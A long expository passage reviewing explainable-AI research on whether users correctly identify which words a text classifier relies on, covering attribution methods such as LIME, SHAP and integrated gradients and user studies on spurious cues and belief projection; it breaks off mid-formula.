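# Whether Users Know Which Features a Text Classifier Uses: What Explanation Studies Show

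## What a text classifier relies on and how users' beliefs about it are recorded

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, and a travel site can use one to mark hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Engineers usually train a classifier on texts that already have labels rather than write its rules by hand. Training determines how much each property of a text counts towards each label. Any property that can affect the output is called a feature. A feature is usually a single word, but it can be broader, such as talk of family or a boastful tone.

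People who see a classifier at work form beliefs about which features it uses. Someone who has watched it flag several gushing reviews may decide that it reacts to superlatives. They can test that belief by removing the superlatives from a review and checking whether the output changes. A stated feature is a word or concept that a person says the classifier relies on. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make the behaviour of such programs understandable, have built tools that highlight the words behind a prediction, and have run experiments to test whether people who see the highlights form more accurate beliefs. Interpreting those experiments requires a clear definition of what it means for a classifier to rely on a word, which depends on the kind of classifier.

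### From words to a probability

The simpler kind is a logistic regression on a "bag of words". The program ignores word order and keeps only a record of which words occur. Every word in its vocabulary has a weight, a number that training has set. The program adds up the weights of the words present, adds a constant (the bias), and obtains a score:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and large positive scores give probabilities close to 1. The score is the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Many working systems replace the ones and zeros with TF-IDF values, which are higher for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere, but the sum is computed the same way.

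Much of the research on users' beliefs is based on one collection of hotel reviews. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, took 400 five-star reviews of Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid crowd workers a dollar apiece to invent 400 more. Their best classifier, which sums weights and a bias as logistic regression does, told the two apart with almost 90% accuracy. Three student judges were between 53% and 62% accurate. The words with the heaviest weights towards "fake" included "Chicago", "my", "luxury" and "husband", while those weighted towards "genuine" included "location", "bathroom" and "small". Ott and colleagues suggest that people who invent a hotel stay have trouble supplying spatial detail and write about things outside the hotel instead. The collection appeals to researchers in good part because hardly anyone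 would guess a cue like "my" unaided.

A similar, invented classifier has a bias of −0.6 and six word weights, with positive numbers favouring "fake": Chicago +1.2, husband +0.8, my +0.6, luxury +0.5, dirty +0.1, location −0.9. A review containing all six words scores 1.7, which corresponds to a 0.85 probability of being fake.

The other kind of classifier in these studies builds on BERT, a neural network from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained the network to fill in missing words from the words on both sides, then trained it further on labelled texts for each task. Each layer of the network recomputes every word's representation, a long list of numbers, from the representations of all the words in the text. An output layer then converts the representation of a special marker at the start of the text into label probabilities. No word has a fixed weight in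 such a model. "Great" may push a review towards "positive" in one sentence and towards "negative" after "not", so researchers have to measure its influence text by text.

Bag-of-words logistic regression and fine-tuned BERT-type models are both old by the standards of AI, and both are still in use. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish text, includes a bag-of-words logistic regression as a baseline. It scored 0.868 on the validation data, against 0.911 for the fine-tuned BERT-type model. On text of an unfamiliar kind, the scores were 0.462 and 0.496. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT-type classifiers with two prompted large language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four standard benchmarks. The BERT-type classifiers did as well or better, with cost and delay one to two orders of magnitude lower. Findings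 from user studies of logistic regression are therefore still relevant to classifiers that people encounter, though less obviously to prompted language models.

### Sensitivity, by deletion and by substitution

Sensitivity is how much the classifier's output changes when someone removes or alters a feature. Deletion is the plainest way to measure it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words one at a time from film reviews and recorded the change in the log-likelihood that a neural network gave to the correct label. Applied to the invented hotel review, deletion gives these results:

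| Word deleted | Weight | Score left | Probability of "fake" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | +1.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| husband | +0.8 | 0.9 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| my | +0.6 | 1.1 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| location | −0.9 | 2.6 | 0.93 | +0.09 |
| luxury | +0.5 | 1.2 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| dirty | +0.1 | 1.6 | 0.83 | −0.01 |

Suppose a user says that the classifier relies on "luxury", "dirty" and "husband". The three most influential words are "Chicago", "husband" and "my" if influence is measured by change in probability, but "Chicago", "location" and "husband" if it is measured by change in score. The lists differ because the logistic curve flattens towards 1, so an increase in score from a starting probability of 0.85 raises the probability only slightly. This user gets one word out of three right on either measure. Another user who named "Chicago", "husband" and "my" would get all three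 right on the first measure and two on the second, for the same beliefs.

It also matters whether a feature can be more than one word. A user might say that the classifier looks for mentions of family, which is a concept. Deleting "my" and "husband" together lowers the probability to 0.57, further than deleting "Chicago" does. The user has named the strongest feature in the review, but a scoring scheme that accepts only single words would not count this answer. No single-word deletion changes the classification to genuine, but deleting both "Chicago" and "my" does, by lowering the probability to 0.48. Li and colleagues searched neural networks for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision.

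Their results also show how much a word's effect can differ from what its ordinary meaning suggests. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the network did better without them. One was "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". A reader who correctly believes that the network responds to praise would still need to see the sentence to work out what the word did there.

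Deleting a word leaves a bag-of-words model with an ordinary input, since any text lacks many words, but it can leave a neural network with a text unlike anything in its training data. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment model rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Blanking out the second comma lowers this to 0.890, which would suggest that the comma contributes to the positive rating. The alternative is substitution, which replaces the comma with another word. The probability is then 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not".

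The answer therefore depends on which substitute someone chooses. Kim and colleagues avoid a single choice by averaging over many candidates, each weighted by how likely BERT estimates it to be in that position. Across 500 texts, their method gave neutral words an average attribution of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for blanking. The choice also matters for a logistic regression, but less. Replacing "Chicago" in the invented review with "city", which has a weight of +0.3, gives a probability of 0.69, whereas deleting it gave 0.62. The results differ because substitution compares "Chicago" with another word the writer could have used, rather than with no word at all.

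### LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and summaries

Users usually see a local explanation, which highlights words to explain one prediction. The strength of each highlight reflects an attribution, a number for how much of the prediction is credited to that word. Users seldom see weights or run deletions themselves.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which gets its attributions by experiment. LIME first makes many copies of the text and deletes a random number of randomly chosen words from each, so some copies lose a single word and others lose most of them. (Some versions replace deleted words with a placeholder such as "UNK", according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method.) It then runs each copy through the classifier. For a copy of the invented review that keeps only "Chicago", "my" and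 "location", the classifier gives a score of 0.3 and a probability of 0.57.

LIME next weights each copy $z$ by its closeness to the original text $x$:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

$D$ is the cosine distance between the two lists of words, and $\sigma$ is a width that sets how fast the weight falls off. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a copy that has lost one of the six words counts for 0.89 and a copy that has lost three counts for 0.25. Last, LIME fits a linear model $g$ to the results. It looks for the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

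$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the copy and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which words the copy kept. At most $K$ words may have a coefficient; a preliminary regression picks them, and an ordinary least-squares fit sets their values. Those values are the attributions.

The coefficients behind the highlights describe changes in probability near one text, so even for a logistic regression they are not the classifier's own weights. If $K$ is three, three of the six words in the invented review get no highlight, although all six affect the output. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a word can matter in one text but not in the classifier's behaviour as a whole, or the reverse.

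SHAP starts from a problem in game theory, how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. The words are the players and the output is the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the Shapley value as the answer:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

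$F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any subset that leaves out feature $i$. The bracket is the difference that adding feature $i$ to $S$ makes, and the fraction weights these differences so that the sum is their average over every order in which the features could be added. The order matters whenever words interact. Suppose a sentiment model gives a probability of "positive" of 0.5 to an empty text, 0.9 to "great", 0.4 to "not" and 0.1 to "not great". Adding "great" first raises the probability by 0.4, but adding it after "not" lowers the probability by 0.3. Its SHAP value is the mean, 0.05. The value for "not" is −0.45, and the two values add up to −0.4, the change from 0.5 to 0.1. The small value for "great" is correct by the formula, but a user could easily misread it as a sign that the word barely affects the model's output.

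The number of subsets doubles with every extra word, so for texts of any length SHAP relies on approximations. Lundberg and Lee showed that one of them is LIME's own regression with a different weighting of the copies. For a linear model whose features vary independently no approximation is necessary, because the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

that is, the weight times the difference between the feature's value in this text and its average value. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a page of the software's documentation, applies this to film reviews and points out two consequences. The values are in log-odds and not in probability. And absent words receive values as well, sometimes as large as those of words on the page: a review that never uses "bad" gains from not using it.

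Comparing with an average review also changes the ranking of words that are present. Suppose "Chicago" occurs in 60% of the training reviews and "husband" in 10%. SHAP then gives "Chicago" 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 and "husband" 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it ranks "husband" first, while deletion ranks "Chicago" first. Neither ranking is an error, because deletion compares the review with the same review minus a word, while SHAP compares it with an average review and so gives less credit to words that are common in the training reviews, such as "Chicago".

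*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a blank input to the real one. For text, the blank input has zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The method averages the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input number, along this line. It then multiplies each number's average gradient by the difference between that number's real and blank values. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the blank.

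A summary covers the classifier's behaviour over many texts, and may be a word list, a set of rules or a few paragraphs of prose. For the invented classifier, the six weights would be enough. BERT has no such list of word weights, so Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, ran a BERT model on about 13,700 hotel reviews and trained a linear "student" to reproduce its answers. They then showed people the 20 words with the largest weights for each label. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the reviews, so for roughly one in eight the summary describes a different decision from BERT's. Ribeiro and colleagues instead selected a small set of local explanations that together cover the important words.

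### Recording what users believe

The obvious way to find out what users believe is to ask them for a free-text answer, which lets them name features in their own terms, including concepts that no researcher thought to offer. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (2020) compared written explanations of this kind with eight models' sensitivity to each word in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The base version of BERT came closest to the human explanations, and a model's accuracy did not predict how close it came. Free-text answers have to be interpreted, though. Someone must decide, for example, whether "it dislikes bragging" covers the word "luxury". Omissions are also ambiguous, because a user who writes "luxury, dirty, husband" may think that "Chicago" is irrelevant or may just have stopped at three words.

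Word ratings remove that ambiguity. The researcher presents a list of words, and the user scores each one for influence or picks the strongest and weakest. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment of this type in which participants also had to state how a given feature would change the prediction. The second question helps because a user may rate "location" as important while believing that it points to "fake". Ratings miss anything that is not on the list, and a user who would never have thought of "my" may give it a middling score because it is listed. One number per word also cannot express a condition such as "great, unless 'not' comes before it".

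In forward simulation, users predict the classifier's output on texts they have not seen before, and their predictions are checked against the actual output. This is probably the most common test of whether people understand a model, but users can pass it with false beliefs or fail it with true ones. A user who believes the classifier relies on "luxury", "dirty" and "husband" will correctly predict "fake" for the invented review, without noticing that "Chicago" contributes most to the score. Another user may know that "my" and "luxury" point to "fake" and "location" points to "genuine". Given a review with all three words, this user may count two against one and predict "fake", although the score is −0.4 and the classifier's output is "genuine". The user was right about which way each word points but did not know the sizes of the weights or the bias.

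Arora and colleagues object that people may learn a few associations without understanding how they combine, and that a test requiring the final label will not detect this partial knowledge. Participants in an earlier simulation study also reported trouble remembering during the test what they had learnt in training. Keeping the explanations on screen during the test does not solve this, since highlights can reveal the label.

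In Arora and colleagues' editing task, participants guess the label of a hotel review, then have three minutes to rewrite it to lower the classifier's confidence in its prediction. The program updates the prediction as they type. Researchers record how far the confidence fell and how often the label flipped, so users can demonstrate partial knowledge, even of a single strong word. In the invented review, deleting "Chicago" would lower the confidence by 0.22, even if the user knew nothing about the other five. Participants see a test review without highlights after every two training reviews, so that they don't forget what they learned.

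The rules of the task limit which beliefs it can record. Edits must not change the experience that the review describes. Participants can change "My husband and I" to "We", but one who suspects that the classifier relies on "dirty" cannot cut the word if that would soften a complaint, so the suspicion goes untested. Participants also see the classifier's output as they edit. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, which over 30 reviews means seeing the output for about 225 different inputs. Some successful edits must come from trial and error, and the final text does not show whether an edit came from a belief the user already held or was a lucky deletion. A log of first edits would be better evidence of what users believed beforehand.

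### Three comparisons

All four methods record beliefs, but studies differ in what they compare those beliefs with. Chen and colleagues, who categorised 32 experiments on explanations, distinguish the truth about the task, the model's behaviour, and a person's beliefs about each. For example, it could be true that invented hotel reviews mention husbands but false that the classifier raises its score for the word "husband", or the reverse. Some well-known experiments measure only knowledge of the task. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) had crowd workers each label 20 hotel reviews with varying amounts of help from a linear classifier, and tested whether they became better at spotting fakes. They could improve by copying the classifier's predictions without knowing which words it used.

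Some studies that do concern the model compare users' beliefs with the explanation. They test whether users take away what the highlights show, or whether users find the highlights reasonable, which is called plausibility. Both depend on presentation as much as on content. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, ran SHAP and LIME on logistic regressions that detect offensive language in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, and found that the default plots garbled between 82% and 98% of the characters in the word labels. The attributions were valid, but no reader could have learnt anything from them. An explanation can also be designed to fit users' thinking. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) first elicits the cues people use to judge reviews, then builds explanations that follow that reasoning instead of the classifier's. A close match between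 those explanations and users' beliefs reveals little about whether users know what the classifier does.

An explanation is faithful if the words it highlights are the ones that drive the model's output. Researchers test this by comparing the explanation with the model, without involving users, and there are real doubts about how faithful LIME and SHAP are. Arora and colleagues point out that agreement between the highlights and the words experts would have marked is evidence only of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

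To find out whether users know which features a classifier uses, a study has to compare their beliefs with the model. The other two comparisons are relevant but don't settle the question. A user who has learnt the highlights perfectly is wrong about the classifier if the highlights are wrong, and a user who ignored them may be right. The most direct check compares the features a user states with the results of deletion or substitution, as in the example of the user who identified one word out of three. Many studies use an attribution method in place of the model, as *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* did with integrated gradients. Errors in the attributions can then cause a user's correct belief to be scored as wrong, or a wrong belief as correct.

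## The view that explanations correct users' beliefs

On this view, users are wrong about classifiers mainly because they lack information that explanations supply. Someone who sees only a review and the label "fake" can't tell which word or words led to the label, and is likely to settle on whichever looks most suspicious. Highlighting the words the classifier relied on narrows the choice. If "Chicago" and "my" are highlighted in many reviews and "luxury" rarely is, a user who suspected "luxury" has reason to think the classifier relies on the other two words instead. This depends on the highlights being roughly accurate. If they are, people who have seen them should describe the classifier more accurately, and predict its labels better, than people who have not.

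### The newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues based their case for LIME partly on a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two sets of texts. They trained it to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. But LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words are shortcuts, features that occur with a label in the training data but are not real reasons for it. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

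Ribeiro and colleagues then removed many of these words by hand and trained a second version. It did worse on newsgroup posts (88.6%) and better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by the usual accuracy score would have picked the wrong version. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of both versions side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. They saw up to six posts, with up to six highlighted words in each. A hundred people tested each of four variations of the display, and in all four they were good at finding the better classifier. They did best when LIME supplied the highlights and the program picked posts that together covered many important words.

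No group saw the posts and predictions without highlights, so it is hard to tell how much the highlights contributed. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and never noticed the problem with the data.

Other workers tried to repair the bad version of the classifier. They were shown ten posts, each with ten highlighted words, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers then deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers took part in the first round, which produced ten classifiers. Five new workers revised each of those, producing fifty, and five more revised each of the fifty, producing 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers knew the web pages existed.

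The retraining is a useful check. Deleting words that the classifier did not use would have left its accuracy unchanged, so at least some of the highlighted words must have mattered. The result is weaker evidence about beliefs, because "Host" was already on the screen and workers only had to recognise that it has nothing to do with religion.

### Snow

In the husky and wolf test, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people what the classifier was using. The test used images rather than text, but it is an early direct record of the features people named before and after seeing an explanation. The researchers trained a logistic regression on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

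The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students wrote down whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same images with explanations and answered the same questions. Three judges decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a possible feature. Of the 27 students, 12 had done so before seeing the explanations and 25 did so afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

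A change of that size is unlikely to be luck. At most two students can have named snow at first and then dropped it. If two did, 15 others took it up, and a split as uneven as 15 to 2 would arise by chance about once in 400 tries. Some students may have worked out the answer for themselves on a second look, which is harder to rule out because no group got a second look without explanations. On the other hand, the judges counted any mention of snow, and at the first attempt the students were all speculating about other patterns too. The count of 12 therefore probably overstates how many had found the answer before they saw an explanation.

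### A mail sorter that users can correct

For text, the best evidence of this kind comes from work on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies word frequencies. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification*, studied the barriers that ordinary users met when they tried to correct one. Users struggled to work out which of its many words to adjust. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, therefore built a program, EluciDebug, that starts with only ten words. It looks like a mail client and sorts messages $d$ into folders $c$ by the rule

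$$\Pr(c \mid d) \propto \Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

Here $\Pr(c)$ is the folder's share of the training messages, $\Pr(w_n \mid c)$ is how common word $n$ is in that folder, and $f_n$ is how often the word occurs in the message. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of word weights plus a constant. This is the same kind of model as the invented hotel-review classifier, with the relative size of the folders as the bias.

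Forty people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes sorting hockey and baseball messages with a program that explained its classifications. Each message came with a word cloud, in which larger words favoured one folder more strongly, and a bar chart of folder sizes. A separate panel listed every word the classifier knew and let users add, delete or reweight words. Another 37 people used a version without explanations, in which they could only file messages.

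Everyone then read three short messages about swimming and tennis, which were the whole training set of a new classifier, and said where it would file 12 further messages and why. Kulesza and colleagues had written the 12 so that a single thing decided each one: an obvious word, a subtle word with no ordinary link to the topic, or the relative size of the folders. A grader who did not know which program a participant had used marked only the reasons, so a lucky guess earned nothing. These are the average scores out of 8:

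| What decided the message | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious word | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle word | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Folder size | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The small difference on obvious words could easily be chance, and people do not need help to suspect that a word like "racket" points to tennis. The difference on subtle words is large, and mistakes about those words are the kind that explanations ought to correct. But the explanation group had a list of the new classifier's important words beside them during the test and could read the subtle ones off it. The other group had the three training messages, which contained the same words, and mostly failed to use them. The list clearly helped, but the scores do not measure how much people would have known without it.

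The folder-size questions come closer to testing what people had learned, since the word list did not cover folder size. People who had spent half an hour with a bar chart of folder sizes scored 1.8 out of 8, and most people in both groups got no folder-size question right. Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge that the chart may not have made the point clear, or that people may have ignored it.

Users of the full program also changed the classifier, on average deleting 7.4 of its ten original words and adding 34.5 of their own. Their classifiers finished with an F1 of 0.85 (a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses), compared with 0.77 for the other group, who had filed almost four times as many messages. In a program like this, users' beliefs come to match the classifier both because users learn how it works and because it comes to rely on words they chose. This second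 effect cannot explain the questionnaire scores, which concerned a new classifier on new topics, but it would matter in any study that asked people about the classifier they had just edited.

Researchers still use this kind of set-up. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), a naive Bayes classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed its top five words for each passage. In a deliberately corrupted version, three words that had strongly indicated computer science indicated history instead. The outcomes in the title are perceived accuracy and trust, which can both change without users learning which words the classifier uses.

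### Predicting a model that follows an odd rule

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) trained a BERT model whose answers nobody could predict from common sense. The model did reading comprehension, so it answered a question by choosing a span of a passage, whereas a classifier would assign a label. They trained it to pick the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. For example, when the question is when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the model answers "recorded", but the correct answer is the 9th century.

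The experiment had 123 crowd workers, who each worked through about 35 questions. They marked the span they expected the model to choose and then saw its actual choice, so everyone got feedback after every question. Some worked from the question and passage alone. Others also saw highlights on the words with the ten highest attributions, either from integrated gradients or from plain gradients, which use only the real input and no blank one. González and colleagues treated each person's first 15 questions as practice and left them out of the main results:

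| | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-rule model: matched its answer | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Odd-rule model: gave the correct answer instead | 48% | 22% | 6% |
| Ordinary model: matched its answer | 45% | 84% | 79% |

Without highlights, people still gave the correct answer about half the time, although this model seldom did. González and colleagues attribute this to belief bias, the tendency to judge by prior belief rather than the evidence given. People did not learn a one-sentence rule from dozens of rounds of feedback, which supports the premise that they learn little from outputs alone. With highlights, most answers matched the model's. Practice also helped, mainly when people saw highlights. Including the first 15 questions lowers the share of matching answers from 58% to 34% for integrated gradients, but only from 16% to 14% without highlights.

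However, participants may have learned how to read the display rather than the rule. The highlights stayed on the screen during the test, and the answer was part of the passage, so a participant could find it by clicking on a highlighted word without working out the rule. Participants also didn't have to state the rule. A text classifier's answer is a label, not a word in the passage, but the same worry leads some researchers to withhold explanations during the test. González and colleagues object that this makes the task so hard that people fall back on their prior beliefs.

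The gains also shrank when the ordinary model's mistakes were less regular. On passages with an added sentence designed to mislead the model, people matched its answers 38% of the time without highlights, 52% with integrated gradients and 49% with plain gradients. The improvement with plain gradients was not statistically significant.

### When the cue is less conspicuous

The main objection to these experiments is that they plant one obvious cue and then test whether people notice it. In one case the cue is snow filling the background of a photograph, and in another it is the word "Posting", which is plainly out of place in an argument about God. Real classifiers seldom go wrong so obviously.

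Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, repeated the LIME experiment in which people choose between two classifiers, but used models that differed less. They trained two convolutional networks, which look for informative phrases in a text, on Amazon reviews. They trained one to completion, reaching an F1 of 0.90, and stopped the other after one pass through the data, at 0.81. Crowd workers saw the top three words or phrases from each model and chose the more reasonable model. Their scores could range from −1 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right). LIME averaged −0.02 and randomly chosen words averaged 0.02. The best of the nine methods averaged 0.07, not significantly better than random.

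A half-trained network probably has no equivalent of "Posting" and is just somewhat worse at everything. University students and graduates did better on scientific abstracts, where the weaker network had been trained on only one subfield of each science. When both networks had classified the text correctly, the best method averaged 0.24, but LIME averaged only 0.02.

González and colleagues found a similar drop in a second experiment, in which 48 crowd workers chose the better of two reading-comprehension models. When the choice was between an ordinary model and the odd-rule model, workers picked the ordinary model 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the choice was between the ordinary model and a smaller BERT that was about 20 F1 points worse, they picked the ordinary model 85% of the time with plain gradients and 52% with integrated gradients, no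 better than chance. In half of the comments on that last comparison, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

Users can choose the better model without knowing which words it uses. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reports the closest text equivalent of the snow test. The researchers planted inconspicuous words in film reviews so that these words effectively determined the label in the training data. One version used six common, neutral adjectives, and others used popular first names or gendered pronouns. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models examined ten misclassified reviews for each version and named the words they thought were responsible. They could also enter their own texts and see the output.

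With integrated gradients, the students identified 31.6% of the planted words. When they saw the most influential training reviews instead, they identified 3.7% and mostly gave up early. Highlighting the important words in those reviews raised the figure to 47.0%. The sample is tiny, and naming six adjectives is harder than naming snow. The study also had no group without explanations, and the students with integrated gradients ran the model 22 times on average, so some of their success may be due to their own experiments. Still, the students missed most of the planted words, even though they were trained and knew that certain words went with a label.

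Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when people do not know that there is anything to find. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend an image classifier for dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers relied on a planted signal and some did not. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. For the classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median ratings were:

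| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that unwarned people did not reject the defective classifiers whichever type of explanation they saw, and that warned people rejected them only when they saw scores for named concepts. Unwarned people who saw highlights did rate a defective classifier lower than a sound one, 3 versus 4, whereas people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. A defender of explanations could cite this difference, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a user who had discovered that a dog classifier relies on a stray tag would presumably rate it lower.

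The study is limited as evidence about text. It mainly measured what participants recommended, not which features they said the model used, and a highlighted word is easier to name than a highlighted patch of pixels. A blurred background, one of the signals the researchers considered, is also hard to highlight at all. In their automated tests on hand X-rays, the highlights' similarity to a correct explanation was at least 0.65 for a hospital tag and at most 0.21 for blur. The result may therefore be too pessimistic for single-word cues. However, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted word shortcuts in text classifiers and found that some popular highlighting methods did poorly even on simple ones.

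Text classifiers can also use cues that, like blur in an image, highlights don't reveal. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* gives the example of a model for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) that relies on how many words the two sentences share. If they share all of them, a correct explanation highlights everything, and the reader learns nothing from it. In both text and images, highlights can only mark what is present, so a user whose sample of reviews doesn't contain the cue can't learn about it from highlighted words, however accurate they are.

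Researchers can now study this without planting cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in training texts and kept those that correlated with a label. They then edited each pattern out of texts without changing the meaning, to see whether a classifier's output changed. On natural language inference, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a closely related model, relied on six. BERT used patterns linked to the label "contradiction" that did not affect RoBERTa. Users of such classifiers therefore have several modest cues to identify, and a correct belief about one model can be false of another trained on the same data.

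## The view that users name the features they would use themselves

Most people asked to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake would already have some idea of how to do it. They might look for gushing praise or a lack of detail about the room. On this view, they assume that a classifier works in roughly the same way, so someone who distrusts the word "luxury" will say that the classifier reacts to "luxury". Hardly anyone will name "my", because it isn't a word they would use to judge a review.

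If users fill gaps in their knowledge with their own method, their mistakes should favour words that a person would find telling, whereas a simple lack of information should produce scattered mistakes. Kulesza and colleagues' mail test fits this view, since people without explanations did well on obvious words and badly on subtle ones. If the view is right, users are also harder to correct than if they only lacked information, because the highlights have to change a belief they already hold.

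### Expecting a machine to choose as people do

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, call this assumption belief projection. Their participants saw a photograph with two possible labels and predicted which one a neural network had given it. The network was wrong about two-thirds of the photographs. The 76 people who saw no explanations predicted 85% of its right answers but only 33% of its errors, roughly what would happen if they had labelled the photographs themselves and assumed that the network agreed. Another group, who saw example images and heat maps of the pixels that mattered, predicted 79% of the right answers and 44% of the errors.

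These figures do not quite establish projection, because participants may just have thought that image classifiers are accurate, without assuming anything about how they work. People are good at labelling photographs, so a participant who expects the network to agree with them will usually make the same prediction as one who expects it to be right.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) largely avoided this problem by using choices that depend on taste. In the study, 300 people in the United States made nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, they gave away 27 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice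 than to the model's.

Participants' predictions also varied with their own choices. In eight of the nine problems, a person whose own answer was 10 above the average expected GPT-4o's answer to be about 3.5 to 5 higher than other people did. To check whether participants were repeating their earlier numbers, He and colleagues included one giving problem that nobody had faced in the first half. More generous people still predicted more generous answers from GPT-4o, while willingness to gamble was much less related to their predictions. Experience with AI tools made no clear difference. Another 300 people predicted other humans' choices instead, and projected their own choices about as strongly.

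The GPT-4o study concerns choices rather than a text classifier's features, but its design is a good model for research on classifiers because it records both what each person would do and what the same person expects of the machine. Technical training may not keep people from thinking of AI systems as human-like. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) cites a study in which AI students and people without that training both attributed human-like mental abilities to AI systems after seeing their explanations.

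Projection could also affect how people read an explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare the highlights they see with the highlights they would have drawn themselves. They express this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,[1-\mathrm{sim}(e, e_c)]\big)$$

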